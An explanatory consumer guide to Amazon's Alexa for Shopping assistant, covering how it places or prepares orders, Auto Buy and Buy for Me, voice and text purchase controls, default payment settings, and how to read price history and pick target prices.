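# How Amazon's Alexa for Shopping Buys Things for Its Users, and What Confirmations and Safeguards Apply

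## What Alexa for Shopping is and which actions it can take

Alexa for Shopping is the AI assistant in Amazon's shopping app and on its website. A customer types or speaks a request in ordinary language, and the assistant answers questions about products, watches prices, fills the cart and, under some conditions, places orders. Amazon launched it in the United States on 13 May 2026 to replace an earlier chatbot, Rufus. The industry calls such software "agentic", meaning that it takes actions for a user as well as answering questions.

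Any US customer with an Amazon account can use Alexa for Shopping for free, without Prime, Amazon's paid membership, or an Echo smart speaker. By contrast, Alexa+, the general-purpose assistant that shares its memory with Alexa for Shopping, initially cost people without Prime $19.99 a month, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). According to Techlicious, however, only Prime members can use Auto Buy, which orders an item once its price falls to a level the customer chose.

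Users open Alexa for Shopping with the Alexa icon, which is in the bottom navigation bar of the app and at the top of the page on a desktop computer. App users can also type a question into the main search bar. On the Echo Show, an Echo with a screen, customers can now browse the full Amazon store by voice or touch. Requests unrelated to shopping, such as dimming the lights, go to Alexa+. In November 2026 Amazon also let customers reach the assistant by text message, at first only in the US and by invitation (Tate, 2026, *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*).

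### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon announced Rufus on 1 February 2024 as a beta test for a small group of US app users. At launch, all its features gave shopping advice, such as what to look for in running shoes, how lip gloss differs from lip oil, or whether a particular jacket is machine washable. Rufus drew its answers from Amazon's catalog, customer reviews, the questions and answers on product pages, and the wider web.

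Amazon introduced AI purchasing in stages during 2025, and the first stages had little to do with Rufus. On 11 February 2025, Amazon began testing search results for products it does not sell, with links to the brands' own sites, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mobile Shopping App Features Products From Other Sites*. The test was labeled "Shop brand sites directly", and the feature is now called Shop Direct. In April 2025, Amazon added Buy for Me, which uses AI to complete a purchase on the other retailer's website at the customer's request. Auto Buy followed in November 2025, inside Rufus. Amazon gave it little publicity, and Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* reported that the details were in a broader announcement about Black Friday deals.

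Most of what Alexa for Shopping does was already possible before its launch in May 2026. The launch connected Rufus to the memory and devices of Alexa+ and added or extended several features, including a full year of price history. Amazon is inconsistent about whether this made a new product. Its launch announcement introduced one, but its older page about Rufus now has a note that Rufus "was renamed", and its current feature guide dates Alexa for Shopping to February 2024. Older instructions for Rufus often describe features that still exist under the new name.

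On 29 October 2026 Amazon announced that the assistant could handle more than 100 everyday actions across a customer's account. It can build shopping lists and gift registries, track a refund, look into an unfamiliar charge, or skip a delivery from Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older service that ships and charges for chosen items at set intervals. *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) reports that all US customers got these actions in the app and on the desktop site.

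Amazon launched the assistant in Canada next, on 12 November 2026. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported the same terms as in the US: it is free on Amazon.ca and in the app, requires neither Prime nor an Echo, and includes a year of price history. MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) lists filling the cart and buying essentials among the assistant's uses. Its abilities vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, where Amazon opened a beta to selected customers in September 2026, it researches, suggests and compares products, roughly as Rufus did in 2024.

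*Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the twelve months before Amazon's results of late October 2026, and that interactions grew 570% year on year. The figure was 350 million in July, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026). The twelve-month period began in autumn 2025, so the total must include people who only ever used Rufus. It also counts anyone who asked a question, presumably far more people than have let the assistant place an order.

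### How a request becomes an action

The assistant is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible text. By itself, the model can only write, so it cannot look up today's prices or charge a card. To act in a store, it needs tools, which are other programs it can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the tool's results come back to it as text. ZenML's *Scaling an AI-Powered Conversational Shopping Assistant to 250 Million Users* (2025) lists tool use, price tracking and automatic buying among the capabilities of Rufus.

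One of Amazon's sample requests is "add my regular dog treats". Amazon has described the parts of its system in more detail than the wiring between them, but assistants with tools generally work through a request like this one in the same way:

1. The model converts the sentence into a task: find a product, then put it in the cart.
2. The sentence does not name a product, so the model calls the order-history system and gets back, say, three purchases of the same brand since the summer.
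3. It calls the catalog to check that the treats are still available and what they cost.
4. It calls the cart system, which adds the item.
5. It writes a reply telling the customer what is now in the cart.

The language model picks the product, and conventional software adds it to the cart. If the customer has ordered two brands of treats before, the model may well pick the wrong one. In this case the mistake does little harm, because the customer sees the cart before paying. When Amazon launched Rufus, it conceded that "the technology won't always get it exactly right", and at that time the worst possible result was a wrong answer.

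In late 2025, Amazon said the assistant used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models, and a custom model that draws on the store's catalog, reviews and customer questions. The assistant accesses them through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running models from different companies. A router chooses a model for each query by weighing capability against speed and answer quality. Rufus began on a single in-house model, and moving to Bedrock made development six times faster, according to ZenML's summary of the Rufus team's account. Buy for Me also runs on Nova and Claude models. Amazon gave this description before renaming the assistant, and companies replace models every few months, so the current versions may differ.

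For questions about products and trends, the system also retrieves passages from publications such as *Good Housekeeping* and *The New York Times* and includes them with the question sent to the model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model more recent and specific information than it learned in training.

Alexa for Shopping also uses Amazon's records about the customer, including past orders, browsing and a "memory" of facts the customer has mentioned, such as children's ages, pets or dietary needs. Since May 2026, Alexa for Shopping and Alexa+ have shared this memory. In Amazon's example, a parent discusses science fair ideas with an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for supplies for "my science fair project" and gets suggestions for a volcano. Customers can ask the assistant what it has stored about them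 and correct that information.

Constantin reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, sees an advantage over outside shopping agents in Amazon's assistant already having the customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details. One such outside agent is Meta's Muse, which Amazon blocked from its site in September 2026. Because the assistant already has these details, a single sentence can be enough to start an order. The customer has nothing left to fill in and therefore fewer chances to notice a mistake.

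### Four levels of action

The assistant's shopping actions fall into four levels, based on how far it gets before a person looks at the result, which largely determines how serious a mistake can be.

| Level | Example | What the customer must still do before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows how an item's price has moved over the past year | Choose the item and check out |
| Notifies | Sends a price alert when a face cream reaches $75 | Open the alert and buy the item |
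| Prepares | Puts frequently ordered cleaning products in the cart | Review the cart and check out |
| Orders | Buys headphones through Auto Buy when they are 30% off, or a backpack from another retailer through Buy for Me | Auto Buy: nothing after set-up. Buy for Me: confirm the order on a checkout page |

A small change in wording can change what Alexa for Shopping does when a product reaches a target price. Among Amazon's sample requests, "Set a price alert for when this face cream is $75" produces a message, while a request to add a sunscreen to the cart if it drops to $10 puts it there without buying it. "Purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less" results in an order that is charged to the user's card and delivered. Each request names a product and a price, so someone skimming them could mistake them for the same feature.

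The verb in a request helps show whether the customer is asking Alexa to buy something, but it is not always reliable. "Reorder everything we used to make pumpkin pie" sounds like an instruction to buy, but according to Amazon's account of Rufus, the assistant added the ingredients to the cart for the customer to review. A price alert doesn't place an order, but a customer who receives one through an Echo can request an order immediately by telling Alexa to buy the item.

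Auto Buy and Buy for Me both place orders, but the customer approves them at different times. With Buy for Me, the AI completes the purchase on the other site only after the customer taps a button and confirms the address, shipping fees, taxes and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. With Auto Buy, the customer ticks a box in advance, and the order may follow weeks later, when the customer is asleep or has forgotten about it. Auto Buy is the only feature in the table that spends money without the customer's approval at the time of the order.

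The account actions from October 2026 are harder to classify under this scheme. Checking a gift card balance clearly counts as informing. "Change my delivery to every three months" places no new order, but it changes when an existing subscription ships and when the customer is charged. Because the customer agreed to those charges when starting the subscription, the change does not count as a purchase in the table. A misheard instruction could still cause a delivery and a charge at the wrong time.

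### Where press reports blurred the levels

Scheduled Actions handle one-time or recurring tasks, such as restocking pet food each month, but the customer still has to place the order. According to Amazon's launch announcement, after a Scheduled Action has run, "all you have to do is review and check out." Much of the confusion in the press concerns this feature. T3's *Alexa Plus is now your personal shopper on Amazon too* says the assistant can "even buy products at your target price using a Scheduled Actions feature", but in its example, sunscreen at £10, the assistant only notifies the customer or adds the item to the basket.

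Like T3, PPC Land missed the distinction between Auto Buy and Scheduled Actions, giving "executing a purchase" below a certain price as an example of what a Scheduled Action could do. On launch day, Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) explained that Auto Buy makes purchases, while Scheduled Actions leave items for the customer to review before checkout.

Amazon's wording is probably partly to blame for confusion about whether Scheduled Actions place orders. The launch announcement introduced the feature under the words "Schedule routine purchases", and the feature guide says the assistant can "proactively shop on your behalf". Someone who reads only the headings would reasonably expect the assistant to buy the items.

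A customer who makes T3's mistake sets up a Scheduled Action for a price drop, waits for a delivery, and eventually finds the item in the cart, perhaps back at its old price. The customer loses only the discount. The reverse mistake is more expensive. A customer used to Scheduled Actions stopping at the cart may tell the assistant to buy something at a given price, tick the box, and expect to review the order before paying. Auto Buy places the order without that review, then notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel.

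## Setting payment, address and voice controls before delegating a purchase

Auto Buy places orders without showing the customer a checkout page. It uses the account's default card and address, as do voice orders. The customer may not have checked these settings in years. An old address that could be corrected during manual checkout may go unnoticed in a delegated purchase until the parcel has been delivered there.

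### The default card and address

According to Amazon's *Buy Now Ordering*, the card a customer uses for a first order automatically becomes the default for Buy Now, Amazon's express checkout. The same default applies to Alexa, Kindle and other one-click digital purchases. It can remain in place after the card is replaced, because some banks send Amazon the new details when they reissue a card, according to Amazon's *Manage Payment Methods*.

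To change the default on the website, the customer opens Your Payments, selects Settings and updates the Default Purchase Preference. Amazon's *Update Your Mobile Buy Now Settings* gives a longer route for the app:

1. Tap the Me icon in the bottom navigation bar, then Your Account.
2. Tap Your Payments, then Settings, then Your purchase preferences.
3. Tap "Make default" under the preferred address.
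4. Select the payment or delivery method for that address.

The new default applies on the website too. Because the app attaches a payment method to each address, changing the default address may also change the card. Someone who makes a sister's address the default to send her a present should check the card as well, and switch back afterwards. Amazon says new settings do not affect orders already in process, so the customer has to change the card for those under Your Orders.

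A card from a health savings account, a US account with tax advantages for medical costs, is a poor choice of default payment method. Amazon accepts some of these cards only as ordinary credit cards and does not restrict those cards to eligible products. Auto Buy would therefore charge an ineligible product, such as headphones, to such a card, and the cardholder might have to report the purchase and pay extra tax.

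Buy Now and Buy for Me both display the stored details before an order goes through, but Auto Buy does not. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), purchases of products and subscriptions through Alexa also use the default payment and shipping settings.

### When the card fails

A declined card does not necessarily stop an order. If Amazon has a problem charging the selected card, "we may charge any other valid payment method associated with your account", according to Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025). Amazon does not promise in this clause to ask first. If a customer's debit card is short of funds, Amazon could charge a credit card kept for emergencies or an employer's card saved during a business trip.

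Payment may also fail some time after the order is placed, because Amazon generally charges a card only once the order has entered the shipping process. A card that was good when the customer set up Auto Buy may therefore fail weeks later, when nobody is monitoring the purchase.

Similarly, Amazon may charge the renewal fee for a subscription bought through Alexa to any payment method on record. It cancels the subscription for non-payment only if all of them are declined.

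Amazon Pay, the company's payment service for other websites, lists "Manage your backup payment methods" among the settings of an Amazon account. That page is worth checking, but the clause in the *Conditions of Use* covers any valid payment method, not just the backups a customer has chosen. Deleting a card is a surer way to keep it from being charged for a delegated order. The customer selects the card in Your Payments and chooses "Remove from wallet".

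### Orders by voice

Voice purchasing is on by default, so a new Echo on an account with a stored card may be able to place orders as soon as it is connected. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists the phrases "Buy [item] now", "Place my order" and "Check out my cart". The last phrase weakens the safeguard in Scheduled Actions, because someone can use it to complete a purchase on an Echo without having looked at the cart.

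In an example from Amazon's launch announcement, a parent finds a laptop for a college student in the shopping app, decides it costs too much and sets a price alert. A few days later, the family's Echo announces that the laptop has dropped to the target price, and the parent tells Alexa to buy it. With the default settings, the laptop goes to the parent's usual address, even if the student lives elsewhere. Everyone in the room also hears the announcement, and any of them could tell Alexa to buy the laptop unless the account holder has restricted voice purchasing.

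The restrictions are in the Alexa app, which is separate from the shopping app. The path is More > Settings > Account Settings > Voice Purchasing. Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* lists the third step as Account Management, so the label may depend on the app version.

| Control | Choice under Voice Purchasing | What it stops | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Purchase Controls: "No one" | All orders by voice | Orders that someone types or taps |
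| Recognized voices | Purchase Controls: "Only recognized voices" | Voice orders from anyone the account holder has not selected | Digital purchases, such as Kindle books |
| Voice code | Purchase Confirmation: "Manage" | Voice orders without the four-digit code | Orders from anyone who has overheard the code |
| Kid skills | Kid Skills Purchasing: off | Voice purchases inside children's voice apps | A child's request outside those apps |

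In the laptop example, a voice code would make Alexa ask for four digits before completing the order. With "No one" selected, the parent would have to buy the laptop in the app or on the website, where the address is easier to check.

Alexa recognizes a person by their voice ID, an acoustic model that Amazon builds from recordings of their speech and that they can delete. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* says that digital purchases "are excluded" and lists Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills and Amazon Pay transactions. A stranger's voice can presumably still buy these. A household more worried about film rentals than parcels would therefore be better protected by the code or the off switch.

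The code can also work with voice recognition. Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices* describes an option to require the code only from speakers Alexa does not recognize, so that adults don't have to say it in front of children. However, the article follows an older menu, and Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* gives only the steps for turning the code on and choosing the digits.

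Under Amazon's terms, the code and the off switch are "for purchases by voice". Customers can also type the same shopping requests to Alexa+ in a browser or shop by touch on an Echo Show. Amazon does not document whether the code protects purchases made by touch, so the owner of an Echo Show in a shared kitchen can't count on it. There is also no reason to expect that turning off voice purchasing cancels an Auto Buy request already set up in the shopping app.

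The voice settings also may not apply to purchases that Amazon does not process. One example in the terms is a customer who gives a credit card directly to the provider of a skill, a voice app that another company makes for Alexa. Amazon takes no responsibility for those purchases.

### Children, guests and the 2017 dollhouse orders

In January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had asked her family's Echo for a dollhouse and one had arrived. When a San Diego television station covered the story, a presenter repeated the request on air. Viewers then complained that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses.

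The Alexa app already had two controls that could have prevented this. That same month, Fortune (2017) described a switch that disabled voice purchasing and a four-digit code that the customer had to speak to confirm an order. The code would have blocked orders triggered by the broadcast, since the presenter could not have known viewers' codes. It would also have stopped the girl, unless she had heard a parent say it. Restricting orders to recognized adult voices now addresses both cases without requiring anyone to say a code aloud.

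Amazon has since added a separate safeguard for kid skills, the voice apps made for children. By default, a parent must approve each voice purchase from Amazon through a kid skill, and Amazon requests the approval by text message. Parents can also block these purchases by following Amazon's *Turn Off Voice Purchasing in Kid Skills*. As the terms describe it, the approval applies only inside a kid skill, so the ordinary voice settings appear to apply when a child tells an Echo to order a dollhouse, as the girl in Dallas did.

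Amazon lets people under 18 use its services only if a parent or guardian is involved, and parents can create profiles for teenagers in their Amazon Household. Even when a teenager has a profile, the account holder accepts responsibility for all activity under the account, no matter who spoke, though this does not determine who bears the loss from an unauthorized charge.

For an Echo that children and guests use, the best starting point is probably "Only recognized voices" with only the adults selected. The parent in the laptop scenario can still order by voice, but speech from the television can't trigger a purchase. A household that never orders by voice loses nothing by choosing "No one".

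### Orders by text message

Customers invited to the text service, which began in November, first accept Amazon's terms and link a phone number, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026). They then text a contact named "Alexa Shopping". Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that the service can buy and reorder products and track prices, and that Amazon planned to invite millions more customers within weeks.

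The reports differ on how much of a purchase the assistant can handle by text. EconoTimes describes written requests that build a cart, which would leave checkout to the customer. Coglianese (2026), in *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*, relays Amazon's statement that customers can have the assistant complete purchases for them. Both may be true, since the assistant already builds carts and completes purchases in the app.

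Neither EconoTimes nor Coglianese describes how a customer confirms an order placed by text. Amazon's Alexa terms also leave this unclear. They enable purchasing "through voice and other options" by default, but they date from May, before text ordering began, and offer only a spoken code. Amazon may well ask for a reply or send a link to a checkout page. Until it documents the step, a cautious customer can text requests to add items to the cart and then check out in the app. Locking the phone also matters more than before, because anyone who picks it up unlocked could presumably text the assistant as its owner.

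Text ordering also gives scammers a new contact to imitate. Amazon reports that 360,000 customers a year ask its customer service whether a message is real. US customers can now ask Alexa for Shopping, which checks a text, email or phone call against Amazon's records of messages it has sent. Amazon automatically receives a report of everything customers submit. It makes sense to ask in the shopping app rather than in the suspicious conversation.

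### Conversation history and memory

Customers can review and manage their conversations with the assistant on the Review Alexa History page, according to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*. The page also includes everything else they have asked Alexa. When a customer taps the microphone in the shopping app, the app sends a recording to Amazon's cloud, where software transcribes it. Amazon's *About Voice Shopping* explains how to review the transcripts. After an unexpected delivery, a customer can find the product in the list of orders, then check the transcripts, which may show whether someone asked for it and in what words.

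The assistant's memory is separate from this history and affects future purchases more. Customers can ask the assistant what it remembers and correct it in the same conversation, for instance by saying that the dog has died or that a child has outgrown an allergy. When the assistant was still called Rufus, Amazon also planned to add activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible to its memory.

The assistant's memory is tied to the logged-in profile across the website, the shopping app, Echo devices, Fire tablets and Fire TV. Two people who share a profile therefore share a memory, and one person's gluten-free diet may affect what the assistant picks for the other. Using separate profiles should prevent this.

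Amazon's guidance does not make clear whether deleting a conversation also deletes the facts that the assistant saved from it. A customer who has deleted something sensitive should ask the assistant again what it has stored about them. Amazon advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa.

### No documented limit on total spending

Amazon documents no cap on total spending on delegated purchases. Its Alexa terms mention the spoken code, the off switch and parental approval, but no limit per order, day or month. Amazon's help index, *Shopping with Alexa*, has no entry for one either, but it omits the page on kid skills too, so a limit could exist elsewhere in Amazon's menus.

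The target price limits what Auto Buy will pay for each item, but not the total across requests. A customer with five requests at $80 each could end up with $400 of orders on Black Friday. The same pages describe no single switch that would pause Auto Buy, voice orders and text orders together, so customers need to check each one separately.

A prepaid card, or one with a low credit limit, can serve as a rough spending cap, but only if the account has no other payment method. If there is a second card, Amazon may charge it when the first is declined. Amazon also saves any new card a customer enters at checkout, so someone who uses another card for one large order has to remove it afterwards to keep the cap in place.

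## Reading price history and choosing a target price

A good target price is low enough to save money but high enough that the item has a realistic chance of dropping to it. The price history on Amazon's product pages is the easiest place to find one, although it has several gaps.

### Opening the price history

A customer can tap the price history link next to the price on a product page, or tap the Alexa icon there and ask "What's the price history?" Amazon offers views of the past 30, 90 and 365 days. Tom's Guide's *Amazon just upgraded its ‘price history’ feature* adds that customers can see when the price last changed. The assistant's written answer may be wrong, so the chart itself is worth checking for an expensive item.

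As of 16 November 2026, price history is available in the US, the UK, Canada, India, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. In June it was available only in the first four, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's Alexa Offers Customers 365-Day View of Price History* (2026). Amazon said in its launch announcement that hundreds of millions of products had a price history. On its current page, Amazon promises the full year of history only on "eligible" product pages and does not explain which ones qualify.

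According to Techwalla's *Amazon Price History Expands to 365 Days*, the 30-day view is enough for everyday items, where the customer mainly wants to avoid a temporary price spike. The 90-day view shows promotions that repeat every few weeks, and the 365-day view shows seasonal lows. For expensive products that have been on the market for years, Techwalla recommends Keepa or CamelCamelCamel, two independent trackers that hold several years of Amazon prices.

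### What the chart leaves out

The chart plots each day's lowest Featured Offer price, according to Amazon's seller notice *Upcoming Improvements to Reference Pricing*. The Featured Offer is the one a customer gets by pressing the main buy button on a product page. The chart leaves out other sellers' offers for the same product, even cheaper ones.

Emplicit's *Amazon expands Alexa price history to 365 days* reports that the chart may use each week's lowest price instead of each day's, which could make a product look cheaper than it usually was. In the seller discussion *Tracking product prices on Amazon using Amazon's own features*, one seller describes running a deal for 12 hours every week. On a chart of weekly lows, that product would appear to cost the deal price all year.

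The price history includes discounts that apply automatically but may omit coupons that the customer has to select, according to an Amazon statement quoted by AO2, an agency that works for Amazon sellers. AO2 suggests that sellers switch to these coupons if they want to run promotions without changing the chart, and EcomCrew's *Amazon Now Shows Shoppers 365 Days of Price History on Product Pages* makes a similar point. The lowest price that was available may therefore be lower than the chart suggests. This matters more for someone who buys by hand after an alert than for someone who uses Auto Buy, which reportedly ignores coupons.

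It is unclear how the price history accounts for shipping. In *Alexa Price History TOTALLY misleading and false*, Seller_kWzASERYhgus6 complained that the history showed the price going up and down and included the words "seller added shipping costs", although neither the price nor the shipping charge had changed in 30 days. Another seller replied that the product did carry a $6.83 shipping charge. Amazon's representative asked for a support case and did not explain the chart. Shipping sometimes seems to be included in the history, so a customer buying from an independent seller should compare the total at checkout.

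The chart shows only prices on Amazon, so a customer who sees a flat line at $170 cannot tell whether another shop has been charging $150. Seller_9lJpo87X0RehK pointed out in *Suggestion!!! Label Prime Day prices on Alexa for Shopping price history chart* that the chart also doesn't label sales events. That seller's product normally cost $259.99 and fell to $223.19 only on Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale for Prime members. Shoppers who saw the dip kept waiting for the lower price, which rarely returned.

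### Setting a price alert

ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* gives the steps for the shopping app. They date from before the renaming, so some labels may have changed.

1. Turn on notifications for Amazon in the app and in the phone's own settings.
2. Open the product page and select the exact size and color, because the alert applies only to that version.
3. Open the assistant and type "Set price alert". It replies with the current price and the lowest price of the past 30 days.
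4. Enter the target price.
5. Check the summary, leave the Auto Buy box empty and tap "Create price alert".

Prime members should take care with the last step, because the Auto Buy box is on the same screen as the alert.

The assistant checks the price every half hour and sends a notification when the item reaches the target. The alert does not reserve the item or hold the price, so the customer should check availability and price on the product page before ordering. The customer can change or cancel an alert by telling the assistant "Manage my price alerts". When ConsumerAffairs wrote its guide, customers could set and find alerts only in the app.

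Two similar requests work differently. Customers who ask Alexa to "alert me to deals on noise-canceling headphones" get daily updates about any matching product, according to Amazon. Customers can also ask an Echo to tell them when a product goes on sale, but Amazon says Alexa monitors the item for only 30 days, so a request made in early October would expire before Black Friday.

### Choosing a target: a worked example

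In this invented example, a pair of headphones has a list price of $200 and usually sells for $170. Over the past year, the price dropped to $149 three times and to $129 once, returning to $170 each time.

| Target price | Times it would have fired | Saving against the usual $170 | Smallest saving the target allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 | 4 | $21 on three occasions, $41 on one | $5 |
| $150 | 4 | $21 on three occasions, $41 on one | $20 |
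| $125 | 0 | None | $45 |

The customer pays the price on the day of purchase, which may be well below the target. The $165 and $150 targets therefore give identical results on this history, because the price was never between them. The results might differ next year if, for example, the headphones drop to $162 and later to $149. A customer with Auto Buy set at $165 would then buy them at $162, which is $8 less than usual, and miss the drop to $149. With an alert instead, the customer could ignore the first drop and keep waiting.

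For Auto Buy, $150 is the better choice. It would have triggered as often as $165, and it guarantees a saving of at least $20. It would also catch a price of $149.99, which a $149 target would miss. The $125 target is $4 below the lowest price of the year and might never trigger. A patient customer could try $130, which would have triggered once and saved $41, but that single low may have been a Prime Day price. Someone who needs headphones this month is probably better off paying $170, since four drops a year are three months apart on average.

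### Why "30% off" is ambiguous

One of Amazon's sample requests is "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off". For the headphones in the example, that means a target price of $140 if the assistant calculates the discount from the list price, or $119 if it uses the usual price. The price would have reached $140 once in the year but never $119.

Amazon uses both kinds of reference price on its product pages. According to Amazon's *Strike-Through Pricing and Savings*, the percentages there are usually based on one of two figures:

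- **List Price** is the retail price that a manufacturer, supplier or seller suggests. Except for books, Amazon displays it only if customers paid at least that much on Amazon, or other retailers offered the product at or above it, in the past 90 days (180 for seasonal products).
- **Typical Price** is the median price that customers paid on Amazon over 90 days, normally leaving out limited-time promotions.

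Amazon's guidance on alerts and Auto Buy does not specify which of these, if either, applies to a customer's own percentage request. *Amazon: Auto Buy Feature*, a post by Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026) on the bargain-hunting site Slickdeals, lists the command "Buy it when the price drops by 20%", which suggests that the drop is measured from the price at the time of the request. On that reading, a customer who asked for 30% off when the headphones cost $149 would be waiting for a price of about $104.

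A percentage is also easier for a seller to manipulate. If Amazon accepts the seller's list price of $250 for the headphones, "30% off" becomes $175, more than the usual price. Amazon tightened its rules in 2026. Since 23 April, it has accepted a list price only if another retailer recently offered the product at that price or customers bought it at that price as the Featured Offer. In reply to the announcement, one seller said that many deals in Amazon's spring sale relied on list prices offered for a single day, and that the new rule should require a longer period.

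Since a second change on 18 May, Amazon includes promotional sales in the Typical Price if the price was below the non-promotional median on more than half of the past 90 days. Suppose the headphones had cost $170 for 40 days and $149 on promotion for 50, with similar sales each day. The Typical Price would previously have been $170. It would now be $149, and the apparent discount would disappear.

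Large percentage discounts deserve particular suspicion. DataWeave's *Amazon Prime Day 2026* found that 94% of discounts of 50% or more were on unfamiliar brands. In consumer electronics, recognizable brands averaged 22.2% off, slightly below the average for lesser-known brands, because the recognizable brands' list prices were more stable.

Setting the target in dollars rather than as a percentage avoids this problem. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested Auto Buy, the assistant asked the user to confirm the pricing details before accepting a request. A customer who has asked for a percentage can check those details for a dollar amount and, if there isn't one, start again with "$150 or less".

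### Price rises before sales events

Concern about inflated reference prices predates Amazon's assistant. Fortune (2022) reported on research that found more than one in five newly introduced list prices came with a price increase. Customers paid about 23% more while the discount claim was displayed than before it appeared.

More recent evidence suggests that prices rise before some sales, but only for a minority of products. Omnia Retail, which sells pricing software, found that average prices rose from €142.78 to €148.28 in the weeks before Prime Day 2025. They fell to €145.50 during the sale and €142.77 afterwards. The average sale price was about 2% lower than the price just before the sale, but about 2% higher than the original price. Only 14.8% of products had risen in price by more than 5%.

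For Prime Day 2026, Omnia Retail's *Only 13.8% of European Products Actually Got a Real Discount* counted a price cut as real if it exceeded 3%. Between 17 and 28 June, the median price of products whose prices rose peaked around the event at 11.1% above its starting level, while the median for discounted products fell by as much as 10.1%. Omnia grouped the products by how their prices moved, so the existence of a group with rising prices proves little, but the timing of its peak is more informative. Seller Snap, which sells software for adjusting prices, studied 100,000 products during the same event and found a genuine discount on 18% of them, close to Omnia's 13.8%.

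Smaller tests had similar results. In October 2025, a Washington Post columnist tracked close to 50 products through Amazon's autumn Prime sale and found an average saving of 0.6%, according to the Miami Herald. The products came from one family's shopping, so the average is a weak guide to the whole store. Fowler's *I tracked Amazon's Prime Day prices. We've been played* describes a TV stand that went from $275 to $379 within days. Amazon had not labeled the stand as a deal, so this was a price rise during a sale, not a fake discount. The British consumer group Which? tracked over 750 home, tech and health appliances in the 2025 Black Friday sales and found that just one in five deals was a genuine bargain (Walsh, *Just one in five Black Friday deals genuine bargains*).

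Amazon disputes this. In response to a Which? investigation of Prime Day, it said that all 32 items examined were cheaper during the event than in the previous 30 days. But an item could have been even cheaper two months earlier, and if its price rose in the weeks before the sale, the 30-day comparison makes the deal look better than it is.

It therefore makes sense to choose a target from the 365-day view, ideally well before the event. Suppose the seller of the headphones raises the price to $189 in early November and cuts it to $165 for Black Friday. On the 30-day chart, that looks like a saving of $24, but the sale price is only $5 below the usual price. Auto Buy would place an order if the target were $165 but keep waiting if it were $150.

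### Amazon's figure of 20% savings

In late 2025, within weeks of introducing Auto Buy, Amazon said that customers using it were "saving on average 20% per purchase". It did not say what price the savings were measured against, and neither did PPC Land when it later repeated the figure.

The size of a discount depends heavily on the baseline. At $149, the headphones cost 25.5% less than the list price, 21% less than the $189 charged in early November and 12% less than the usual price. Taking 20% off the list price gives $160, only $10 below the usual price. Taking 20% off the usual price gives $136, and the headphones sold for that or less only once in the year. Amazon's figure would be impressive if measured from the usual price, but fairly ordinary if measured from the list price.

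Even with a known baseline, the average would partly reflect the targets customers chose. Someone who asks for 20% off either saves at least 20% or buys nothing, and requests that never lead to a purchase are left out of the average. The average also doesn't measure how much Auto Buy itself contributed, because a customer who responded promptly to a price alert would usually have paid the same price. Some customers may also have spent more overall by buying things they would otherwise have done without. ConsumerAffairs' *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products* sensibly advises setting alerts only for items the customer already planned to buy.

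## Having an item bought automatically at a target price

Auto Buy works much like a limit order on a stock exchange, where an investor instructs a broker to buy a share if its price falls to a certain level.

### Setting up a request

In November 2025, customers could set up Auto Buy only by typing or speaking to Rufus or Alexa+. Amazon has since added it to product pages, according to Resell Calendar's *Amazon Rolls Out Auto-Buy Feature for Prime Members*. Pope's *Amazon “Add to Auto Buy” Button Forces Sellers to Rethink Pricing* gives the new button's label as "Add to Auto Buy". Setting up Auto Buy through the assistant in the shopping app takes the same steps as setting up a price alert, except that the customer can type or say an instruction to buy, such as "Buy this item if it hits $25", and must tick the "Auto Buy" box on the review screen before tapping "Create price alert".

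Ticking the box is the only confirmation Auto Buy requires. According to the ConsumerAffairs guide, the final button has the same label whether or not the box is ticked, so a customer can authorize a purchase by tapping a button that mentions only an alert.

When a customer speaks the request into the app's microphone, the assistant likewise repeats the item and the target price and asks whether the customer wants Auto Buy. An Echo without a screen has no box to tick, so Alexa presumably asks for a spoken yes, but Amazon's help page on shopping with Alexa+ does not mention Auto Buy and lists only commands for placing and canceling orders. The app is safer for expensive items because the customer can read the terms before agreeing.

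Starting from the product page also helps. Cobalt_Blue_FF warns that a customer who isn't viewing an item has to specify exactly which product they mean. "Buy the Sony headphones at $75" could match several models, and the assistant might choose one the customer has never looked at.

In January 2026, the website accepted typed Auto Buy requests but directed customers to finish in the app, according to the same post. That may have changed, because Amazon's holiday shopping guide, updated on 9 November 2026, lists auto-buying among features "in the Amazon Shopping app and website". The guide doesn't specify which of those features work in both.

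### From the request to the delivery

While the request is active, the customer doesn't have to stay logged in or reopen the product page. Until Amazon places the order, they can change the target price or withdraw the request by telling the assistant "Manage my Auto Buy requests". According to the ConsumerAffairs guide, they can also do this in the app under Account > Your Price Alerts > Manage Price Alerts. Customers can also switch off Auto Buy for a single item there, which presumably leaves an ordinary price alert in place.

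Once Amazon has placed the order using the customer's default card and sent a notification, the customer has 24 hours to cancel the order in Your Orders. Chain Store Age, a retail trade magazine, reports that cancellation is free.

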